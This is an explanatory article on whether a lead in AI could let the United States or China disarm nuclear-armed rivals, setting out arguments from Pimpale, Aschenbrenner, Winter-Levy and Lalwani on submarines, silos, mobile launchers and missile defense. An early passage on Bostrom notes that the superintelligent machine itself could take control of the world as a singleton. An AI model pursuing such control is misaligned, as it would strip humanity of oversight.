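# How a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed rivals

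## Decisive strategic advantage and the nuclear second strike

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to impose one's will on all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually describes what a country might gain from a large enough AI lead. An AI lead is the gap, in months or years of progress, between the best AI a country can use and the best its rival can use. A country with a large lead might design better weapons, build them faster and win any conventional war it chose to fight. It would still have to fear a much weaker state with nuclear missiles, which could destroy its cities even after losing every battle. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear deterrence therefore matters more than the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms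 humans at most economically valuable work). They write that if deterrence holds, the winner of that race will not rule the world.

### From world domination to an advantage over states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the AI debate with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far exceed human intelligence. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build such a machine would gain enough technological and other advantages to take control of the whole world. A project that used its advantages this way could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A state, a company or the machine itself could hold the decisive advantage.

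Later writers mostly kept the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" but changed who would hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts statements by researchers, company heads and policy writers into families. Proponents of what it calls the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to neutralize its opponents quickly, cheaply and at little risk to itself. They usually have in mind a superpower or a coalition around one.

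Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, narrow the idea further, to a "decisive military advantage" over states that lack superintelligence, and set two conditions for it. First, the jump in military capability has to be extremely fast or discontinuous, because a gradual one would let rivals build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see what was coming and interfere. Second, the new capability has to undermine existing deterrents, particularly nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They argue that the race is extremely dangerous if those people are right, but don't argue that either condition will hold.

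The condition about deterrents separates a decisive advantage from ordinary military superiority. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might well win an all-out war with China today, but that it would not risk losing a major American city to do so.

Nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable retaliation, comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage. It is still narrower, because a country can have primacy over one rival but not others, while a decisive strategic advantage has to hold against everyone. A country might have primacy over North Korea, which has perhaps 60 assembled warheads, and be nowhere near it over Russia, which has thousands. It would also have to use its threat to make the rival obey, which the United States found hard to do even during its nuclear monopoly of the 1940s.

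### Mutual assured destruction

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's military forces, here its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. A first strike aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The weapons the rival could still fire afterwards are its surviving force, and a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability. Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two countries could inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after being struck first. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), it began restraining war between great powers in the late 1950s.

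How much damage is "unacceptable" is a political judgment about what leaders would risk, and there is no agreed number. If losing a single city is unacceptable, a first strike has to be close to perfect. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads would leave about 18. Missile defenses might stop some of those, but the attacker would still have to succeed against every part of the force at nearly the same moment, because the defender needs only a small remnant to retaliate.

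Some states further reduce an attacker's chance of success with launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation once sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Their missiles can leave their silos before the strike reaches them, but a false alarm could start a war. Russia's published deterrence policy, last updated in 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026).

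China's position is less clear. The Pentagon believes that China intends to move to launch on warning, and points to new silos for quick-firing missiles, probably five early-warning satellites, and exercises that rehearse such a launch. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that the same evidence fits a plan to disperse forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without necessarily firing on warning.

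The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. A country that could disarm the other two would have reason to think it might win such a war.

### Why each part of a nuclear force survives

The United States spreads its long-range nuclear weapons across a triad of land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Russia also has a triad, and China now has a smaller one. Both countries put many of their land-based missiles on vehicles. Each of these types of weapon survives for a different reason, so finding a way to destroy one does little to help an attacker destroy the others.

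Silos are hardened underground tubes at known locations, so their protection depends on concrete, numbers and speed. Pimpale notes that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon, and that silo-based missiles have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear launcher and the communications hardest to disrupt. American crews can launch theirs within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The silos in China's three new fields are about three kilometers apart, so each must be targeted separately, and they are too far inland for US conventional cruise missiles to reach. An attacker who cannot tell full silos from empty ones has to target both.

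A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a long-range missile. It lacks a silo's concrete protection, but it can leave its garrison to hide. An attacker can easily destroy it if they know where it is when they strike, but tracking it until then is very hard. China can also put launchers inside tunnels scattered over large mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear power could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. That conclusion is based on the sensors and weapons that exist now.

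Submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles survive by staying hidden. Wolfe (2026), testifying to Congress for the US Navy command responsible for these weapons, called the submarines the most survivable leg of the nuclear triad. A submarine is vulnerable once found, but an attacker must first find it hundreds of feet down in a very large ocean. Goldstein and Salib point out that physics limits how well a signal such as engine noise travels through churning seawater.

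How well a submarine can hide depends on how quiet it is. One estimate put China's first Type 094 boats at two orders of magnitude louder than the stealthiest Russian or American ones, though the newer version is probably quieter. Kristensen and colleagues therefore expect China to keep its submarines in a protected "bastion" close to home during a war, in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea. From the South China Sea, however, even the newer JL-3 missile cannot hit the continental United States, and from the Bohai Sea it can reach only the northwest.

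Bombers on the ground are about the most vulnerable part of a nuclear force, so they survive by taking off before an attack arrives. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping land-based missiles, warns that without them an enemy could destroy the bombers and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers on daily alert so they could take off in time. Russian bombers today do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and arming them would take hours or days.

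### Peacetime and crisis

Most of these protections work much better with some warning. Launchers have to leave their garrisons, submarines have to leave port, and crews have to load bombers. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

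China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, under the control of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Analysts describe six stages leading to a launch. The first is day-to-day readiness, and the next three are classes of increasing preparation. In the highest class, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch once a formal order arrives. In the fifth stage, a preparatory order sends mobile units to their launch sites, and in the sixth, the Commission issues the formal order.

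A surprise attack during a calm period would therefore meet a Chinese force with few warheads on its missiles, while an attack after weeks of tension would meet loaded missiles on launchers that had already scattered. Kristensen and colleagues think the second case is much more likely, because a nuclear attack would probably follow rising tension and perhaps conventional fighting. A claim about disarming China means little unless its author specifies which of these postures the strike would meet.

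Nuclear forces can also be less ready than they appear on paper. US intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption in China's missile force had left some silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch. Satellite images from that spring show covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes it less likely that the Central Military Commission would hand warheads to the military in peacetime.

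### The arsenals in 2026

Governments keep the size of their arsenals secret, so public figures are estimates. The most widely used come from a small team at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces. The totals below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally with figures for 2026. The American breakdown comes from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at air bases. China deploys so few that a breakdown would not be very useful.

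| | Military stockpile | Deployed | On land-based missiles | On submarine missiles | At air bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 892 | 704 | 200 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 970 | 300, plus 100 in Europe |
| China | 620 | about 34 | – | – | – |

Wolfe told Congress that submarines carry over two-thirds of deployed American warheads, while the table gives 55 percent. His figure probably excludes the bomber weapons at air bases, which are not loaded onto aircraft. Without them, the submarine share rises to 71 percent.

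The United States has 14 missile submarines with 20 missiles each, and about 12 are operational if two are in overhaul, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The website PolicyRisk puts 8 to 10 of them at sea at any time, though this figure is approximate. If 970 warheads were spread evenly over 12 boats, each would carry about 80, and between 650 and 800 would be at sea on a normal day. An attack that destroyed everything except one submarine would leave about 80 warheads. Pimpale writes that a submarine can carry "hundreds" of warheads, which is too high for the American boats. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* gives an average of four or five per missile and a maximum of eight, or 160 per boat. The argument still holds with the lower number, since 80 warheads is far more than any plausible threshold for unacceptable damage.

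China's six ballistic missile submarines carry 12 missiles each. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that at least one boat is at sea intermittently. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed all six in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. That day, China's ability to retaliate depended almost entirely on its land-based weapons.

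The land force is also the fastest-growing part of China's arsenal. China is building about 350 new silos, 320 of them in the three desert fields, in the largest expansion of its nuclear forces ever. The Pentagon says more than 100 of the desert silos probably hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though it could have happened between pictures. The silos matter to an attacker even before China fills them, because aiming one warhead at each of the 350 would use up about a fifth of the strategic warheads the United States has deployed.

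The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from the low 200s in 2020. But China added only about 20 in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, and would need to add something like 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 on schedule. Past American projections also give some reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon reported in 2020. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have less than a quarter of Russia's stockpile. But a second strike depends on how many weapons survive and can reach their targets, so China does not need to match any other country's stockpile to have enough for deterrence.

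### Three views of what an AI lead would do

Writers who accept most of these facts still disagree about whether nuclear deterrence would survive a large AI lead. Pimpale thinks such a lead could disarm a nuclear rival by making it affordable to find and destroy the rival's forces and intercept whatever was left. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, but they give reasons why deterrence might survive. They argue that nuclear weapons are simple, dispersed and not networked, and that a state that saw the danger coming would harden them further. A country ahead in AI might also prevail without disarming its rival. A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high, so the leader might win a series of proxy wars and regional contests without the rival using its nuclear weapons.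 Goldstein and Salib expect those gains to stop at the rival's own borders. To gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, the leader would also need to get what it wanted from the rival itself while the rival's arsenal was still intact.

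## The case that an AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

The most detailed argument that an AI lead could disarm a nuclear power comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), he argues that an attacker could disarm a rival mostly with technologies that engineers already understand: surveillance satellites, accurate missiles and interceptors. So far these have cost too much, or taken too long to build, in the numbers a first strike would require. He thinks AI would break deterrence indirectly, by doing much of the design and engineering work and so making these technologies affordable for the country with the better AI.

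In a shorter version from June 2026, Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral horror that surrounds nuclear weapons. He thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept all six out of reach. Cost seems a poor explanation for the moral horror, but he expects more accurate missiles to weaken it by allowing smaller warheads and far fewer deaths.

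### An earlier and bolder version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more sweeping case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by a century in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner puts that coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

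He expected the same advantage to work against nuclear forces. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, huge numbers of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thought a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological lead does to a conventional army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from its defeat about whether the coalition could have prevented nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner's example of missile defense has a similar problem. Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of the roughly 300 missiles and drones that Iran launched in 2024. That is an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if the three or so that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel might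 have lost three cities.

Pimpale's argument requires much less of AI. His earlier essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, gives two reasons to expect familiar weapons to come first. Known technologies are easier to finish than unknown ones, and a country that could already win would have little reason to wait for something better while its rivals caught up. He notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about three decades before anyone built one.

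This also makes his argument easier to check, because satellites and interceptors have prices, production rates and known limits, while it is hard to say anything useful about what a superintelligence might invent.

### From an AI lead to a small surviving force

The argument starts with the claim that an AI lead grows, because the country with better AI should be able to use it to speed up its AI research. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate commonly believe that even a small lead becomes impossible to close once AI does most AI research. Pimpale thinks the United States is only about seven months ahead of China now. But he suspects that leading developers have stayed close together largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and that governments could stop this once they treated AI as a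 matter of national security.

The leading country then uses its AI for military research. One engineer could do the work of many by handing most tasks to AI agents and doing only what the agents can't, such as running experiments. Those remaining tasks limit how much faster research can go. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, the project can go at most five times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Pimpale accepts that it applies here.

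The most important step in Pimpale's argument is that cheaper engineering should make weapons cheaper. He explains it with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends, and will lose the arms race. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would spend ten cents for each dollar its rival spends.

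These prices are only illustrative. The example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale generally forecasts a tenfold fall in the price of military hardware, which would only bring the two sides level on cost. He is more optimistic about American interceptors, which he thinks could fall from about $70 million each to $3 million.

Pimpale bases his forecast on aerospace companies' spending. Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, law, finance and sales. Nearly all the administrative spending and most of the research spending pays for mental work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching rockets, which covers some office work as well as welding, assembly and materials. If AI made research and administration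 free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require large savings on building and launching.

Pimpale expects some of those savings to come from parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers the cost of design and testing, which is spread over a small number of sales. He expects bigger savings in defense than in commercial aerospace, because defense companies spend more on paperwork and have to hire from a small pool of people with security clearances. His forecast does not depend on better robots, which could reduce costs further.

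With lower costs, the leading country could build several very large projects at once. Satellites and underwater drones would find the rival's hidden weapons, accurate missiles would destroy them, and interceptors would shoot down the few missiles the rival could still launch. The leader could then attack, or threaten to. Pimpale thinks the threat alone would give the leader enormous leverage, because it could credibly claim it would win almost any war.

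The leader would also have to finish before the rival could adapt, and nuclear forces adapt slowly. Pimpale estimates that new satellites would take at least a year or two even with very advanced AI, while new submarines would take at least five to seven. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar point about the American Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century.

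A paper published by OpenAI describes a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI is speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines had deployed, sensing would have made a century of ordinary progress. That would put it about fifty years beyond the level expected when the class retires. A tenfold speedup is a very strong assumption for a field that depends on experiments at sea. But even at three times the ordinary rate, sensing would reach the level expected for 2080 by about 2047, when the submarines would still have decades left in service.

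Some people who oppose a race for advanced AI accept much of this reasoning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons could endanger a second strike. It cites this danger to deterrence as a reason to slow down.

### The assumptions behind the scenario

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. By then, AI does almost all routine office work and most programming. He imagines something like digital colleagues that work around the clock, faster than people, and share knowledge with each other. They need not be superintelligent. The United States and China both use them throughout their armed forces and defense industries, but one country is well ahead.

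At least one part of this, AI's ability to complete long software tasks on its own, is arriving early. Pimpale expected AI to handle tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Only the United States or China can be the leader in this scenario, because only they have a leading AI industry, a large defense budget, access to advanced chips and a nuclear arsenal. Russia has the arsenal but no significant AI industry, so Pimpale treats it only as a target. He expects Russia's military to use freely available models several years behind the best ones.

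He mostly leaves out the other nuclear states, though he notes that alliances could force an attacker to deal with several arsenals at once. If China attacked the United States, for example, Britain and France might retaliate. The omission is significant because a decisive strategic advantage has to hold against every rival.

Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to go from a sufficient AI lead to the ability to disarm its rival. Two years looks optimistic, because his own estimates are two to four years for a system to find submarines and three to five for missile defense. The whole effort would therefore take at least three years unless the leader had started early. The United States has started on both, with radar satellites due to launch from 2028 and a missile defense program called Golden Dome.

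He doesn't say how large a "sufficient" lead is. In practice it means a lead large enough to disarm the rival before it can respond, which makes the estimate hard to test in advance.

The scenario also unfolds gradually, which conflicts with the condition Katzke and Futerman describe, that the jump in military capability be very sudden. Pimpale concedes that a decisive advantage is less likely when AI improves slowly, because several projects can advance together. He replies, in effect, that the leader doesn't need a sudden jump if it can keep producing new systems faster than the rival can produce countermeasures.

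### The work that AI would have to take over

Pimpale expects people to keep doing the parts of each project that AI does worst, but the argument still depends on AI doing a large share of seven kinds of work.

- Software is the most advanced. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and better software would help with nearly every military function in the scenario.
- Electrical design covers circuit boards, specialized chips and wiring. AI companies are already training models to do it.
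- Mechanical design is more speculative. Pimpale found that models still made frequent mistakes about physical objects, which he blames on a lack of training data. He expects companies to pay for that data once the work is valuable enough.
- Physics research could lead to better sensors. Pimpale described the models of early 2026 as knowledgeable but not very creative, although they had already begun to make discoveries in mathematics and physics. A new sensor also has to work in the ocean, and testing it there takes time.
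- Systems integration means making satellites, drones, radars and interceptors work together. It requires knowledge of several branches of engineering at once.
- Project management suits AI well, in Pimpale's view, because large teams lose a lot of time to people not knowing what others know. AI is good at writing documentation and summaries, and copies of a model could in theory pass on what they have learned directly.
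- Production scale-up is the step from a working prototype to reliable manufacture in large numbers. It is the weakest part of the case. Much of what factory workers and engineers know has never been written down, so AI can't easily learn it, and mistakes cost far more than they do in a prototype.

Pimpale calls production scale-up the largest technical uncertainty for both finding submarines and missile defense. If AI gave the leader excellent prototypes but couldn't scale up their production, the rival could still retaliate.

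### Where AI is the limiting factor

The military functions differ a great deal in how much they depend on AI. The table follows Pimpale's assessments.

| Function | Where the technology stands | Is AI the limiting factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean surveillance | No country can plausibly find all of a rival's missile submarines | Partly. AI could pick out fainter signals and help design sensors, but wide coverage requires many satellites |
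| Land surveillance | Commercial radar satellites can already image moving trucks | No. A country could build a tracking network today |
| Fusion of sensor data | No single sensor can find every submarine, so an attacker would have to combine several kinds | Yes. This is almost entirely a software problem |
| Underwater drones | Drones can't yet trail a submarine for long without human help | Mostly. They need better judgment, but also a quiet, long-lasting power source |
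| Missile guidance | Some short- and medium-range missiles are accurate to about 50 meters, but no intercontinental missile was in 2017 | Partly. Much of the remaining work is software |
| Interception | Most of the components have existed in some form since the 1980s | Not directly. The limits are price and production volume, which AI might improve |

Inadequate AI is the main obstacle only for combining sensor data and for underwater drones. For the other capabilities, the attacker mostly lacks money, factories or time, which fits Pimpale's claim that AI would affect deterrence through its effect on costs.

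Tracking mobile launchers is the clearest case where the technology already exists. These truck-sized vehicles drive on roads, and the United States is building satellites that should be able to follow them. Pimpale thinks AI would help slightly, by speeding up manufacturing and combining images from different satellites. He also thinks a rival could hide its launchers again within months using cheap countermeasures.

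The table omits launch on warning because he considers it the part of the problem that depends least on AI. He argues that existing weapons can already arrive before leaders could assess a warning and order a response.

Better guidance would let an attacker use smaller warheads, which produce less fallout. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation of an attack on American missile silos in which fallout killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. He thinks a first strike with very accurate missiles and very small warheads might kill tens of thousands.

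The attacker might also need fewer warheads. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2006 that destroying Russia's fixed nuclear targets would take 2,890 warheads, over a thousand more than the United States has deployed today.

The United States may have had some ability to disarm the Soviet Union during the Cold War. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that under generous assumptions the United States might have been able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy could also track most Soviet missile submarines, and a former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled knowing exactly where they were. The Navy seems to have since lost this ability. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that it could reliably find even China's relatively noisy submarines in a crisis.

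China and the United States would face different problems as attackers. China would not have to find mobile launchers, because the United States has none, but it would have to search much of the Atlantic and Pacific for American submarines. It would also need many more warheads, since its stockpile of about 620 is not much larger than the number of loaded American silos. The United States would have to find China's mobile launchers. It would know roughly where to look for Chinese submarines, but would have to search waters that the Chinese navy defends. Pimpale thinks it is unclear which country would have the easier task at sea.

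### Three conditions that have to hold together

Pimpale concludes that no single breakthrough would be enough. Three things would have to become true at the same time:

1. The rival cannot launch its silo-based missiles before the strike reaches them.
2. The attacker can find, suppress or destroy most of the forces that survive by hiding, especially submarines.
3. Missile defense can stop whatever is left.

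Missile defense would have to intercept any warheads that the strike failed to destroy. If Russia launched on warning, hundreds of its roughly 900 warheads on land-based missiles could be in flight before the attack arrived. If China attacked the United States and missed one submarine, China would face about 80 warheads.

Small differences in the surviving force matter because the defense has to stop every warhead. If it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all of them is about 82 percent against 20 warheads (0.99^20), 45 percent against 80, and 5 percent against 300. An attacker who wanted a 90 percent chance of losing no city could leave only about ten warheads intact. This calculation treats each interception as independent, which favors the attacker if one good decoy would fool many interceptors.

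With a strong enough missile defense, the attacker also wouldn't need perfect surveillance of the oceans, because it could stop the missiles from a submarine it missed. This is why Pimpale says missile defense makes the whole plan viable. He thinks an advanced system could probably stop a few dozen missiles, but not an intact arsenal. Better surveillance would have limited strategic value without missile defense.

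*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is generally more skeptical, but reaches a similar conclusion about combining a first strike with missile defense. It argues that neither would be likely to succeed alone, but that a strike could plausibly destroy enough weapons for a limited defense to handle the rest. It still concludes that the United States would probably fail against China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces.

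The rival's alert level affects all three conditions. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the easiest case, because nearly everything except a few submarines would be at a known location. But a first strike would take months of preparation across several military branches. If the rival found out, it could raise its alert level and disperse its forces. Pimpale calls this coordination problem by far the biggest uncertainty in defeating launch on warning.

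Success against one part of a rival's nuclear force could also make another part harder to destroy. A country that feared for its submarines might keep its mobile launchers on the move in peacetime, and the attacker would then have to track them constantly.

### Building in the open or in secret

A country could build this capability openly or try to hide it. In an open build-up, the leader would make clear that it could win a nuclear war and that resistance was hopeless. The rival might then give in before anyone was killed. Spies could do little to ruin this plan, because the leader would want the rival to know about it. But the rival would have years to work on countermeasures, and Pimpale accepts that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than taking it away. The leader would have to rely on its AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next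 one.

A hidden build-up would give the rival less time to respond. But a secret weapon can't coerce anyone, so the leader would gain nothing until it attacked. It would then have to accept the deaths that a nuclear strike would cause and the risk that some of the rival's missiles would get through its defenses. The build-up would also have to stay secret for years, and a single successful spy could expose it.

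Some parts of the plan suit secrecy better than others. Surveillance satellites have civilian uses, so a rival might not recognize their purpose. Secrecy would be especially valuable for finding mobile launchers, because the rival could quickly hide them again. Pimpale thinks a large missile defense system would be very hard to disguise and fits an open build-up much better.

The version of the attack he considers easiest is a surprise strike on a relaxed rival. But the attacker also needs missile defense, and would spend three to five years building it in plain view, which would give the rival good reason to become more alert. The attacker could describe the interceptors as purely defensive, but that may not reassure anyone. China protested strongly when the United States deployed a much smaller system, THAAD, in South Korea, even though it had an obvious use against North Korean missiles.

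An open build-up avoids this contradiction, but the rival would then be on alert and have more of its forces hidden. The leader would need much better surveillance and a stronger missile defense to make its threats believable. Pimpale expects rivals to react even before these systems are complete, by enlarging their arsenals, relying more on launch on warning and giving themselves less time to decide.

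## The case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Pimpale asks whether a first strike could work technically and leaves open whether any government would order one. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think that the technology would probably fall short, and that a leader would have good reason to hesitate even if it worked. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Lalwani is a former White House director for technology and national security. They made their case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and then at length in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours.

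People who think deterrence would survive still expect AI to help with almost every part of a first strike. They doubt that this help would be enough, because a rival can retaliate with only a few surviving weapons, so the attacker has to be almost certain of destroying them all. The attacker can't test whether it could do this, and the rival keeps changing its forces.

### Why a few survivors are enough

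Theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis held that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side is more willing to risk nuclear war. Winter-Levy calls this the "balance of nerves". The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, but the United States can't make Russia give way on its territory or the survival of its government. Russia cares more about those things than the United States does, and it can always threaten to escalate.

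Mutual deterrence works only while both sides are vulnerable. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, point out that Schelling's models assume each side can inflict unacceptable damage. If one side could escape nearly unharmed, its greater strength would matter again. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument therefore depends on some of the rival's weapons surviving an attack, and on the attacker believing that some would.

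Killing the rival's leaders or cutting their communications might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open if he or she concluded that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leadership stopped responding. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets fully deployed it, but an attacker would have to assume it works.

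Some strategists go further and think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough to discourage an attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, NIDS, describes this optimistic school.

### What a 95 percent effective strike would leave

Even if a first strike destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5 percent could do vast damage to the United States (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). The table shows the size of that 5 percent, based on 2026 estimates from the Federation of American Scientists.

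| Force under attack | Warheads | Left after a 95% effective strike | Left after a 99% effective strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, deployed | 1,796 | 90 | 18 |
| Russia, whole stockpile | 4,400 | 220 | 44 |
| China, deployed in peacetime | about 34 | about 2 | probably none |
| China, whole stockpile | 620 | 31 | 6 |

For Russia, the number of deployed warheads is the most useful figure, because much of the rest of its arsenal is in storage or couldn't reach the United States. If half of the 90 surviving warheads failed or were intercepted, 45 would still arrive, enough to hit each of the 22 largest American cities twice.

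The Chinese figures depend on when the attack comes. In a calm period, a strike that destroyed 95 percent of the deployed warheads would leave about two. The attacker would also have to destroy the storage sites, or China could load the warheads stored there onto its remaining missiles. If China had already armed and scattered its forces, up to 31 warheads might survive, though some would be on missiles that can reach American bases and allies but not American cities. The example is therefore very persuasive for Russia, fairly persuasive for China in a crisis, and much less persuasive for a surprise attack on China in peacetime.

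A percentage can also make an attack sound more successful than it would be. If China destroyed every deployed American warhead except the 80 or so on one submarine, its strike would be 95.5 percent effective, but the submarine could still destroy dozens of Chinese cities.

An excellent missile defense might intercept only about ten warheads, so an attacker would first have to destroy 99.4 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, or 98.4 percent of China's whole stockpile.

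Strategists disagree about whether a 95 percent effective strike would be pointless. In the long-running dispute Winter-Levy describes, most academics think that numbers hardly matter unless the attacker can destroy practically everything. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The same dispute shapes American policy toward China. According to NIDS's *Two Schools of Thought on the Logic of Nuclear Strategy*, some American strategists would accept mutual vulnerability with China, while others want to keep improving the weapons that could limit a Chinese attack.

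Losing two cities is much better than losing 20 but much worse than losing none, so damage limitation is a good reason to strike only if a nuclear war already seems unavoidable.

### Certainty without a test

A navy can practice following one submarine, but nobody can rehearse a first strike, which would have to destroy every submarine, silo and mobile launcher at the same moment. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on a rival's nuclear command have the same problem. A trial on the real network could look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to test on a model, which would only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

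AI doesn't remove this difficulty, because it also needs data to learn from, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, is more optimistic about simulation. It predicts that AI will let planners test ideas such as damage limitation across many scenarios, though it doubts that leaders will get a "crystal ball". Planners could use simulations to learn which of their assumptions matter most, but not whether those assumptions are true of the rival's actual forces.

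An attacker can gather some of the evidence it needs in peacetime. A navy that trailed every enemy submarine for a year would have good reason to trust its sensors. But the rival might behave very differently in a crisis, and it might have kept its best countermeasures hidden until then.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher still has to send its location to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. He thinks so many things could go wrong, especially against a rival that is trying to hide, that an attacker would probably hesitate.

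The rival also adapts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many ways of hiding or protecting nuclear forces are cheap and simple, so a country doesn't need equally good AI to use them. Its forces don't have to be invisible, as long as the attacker can't be sure of having found them all.

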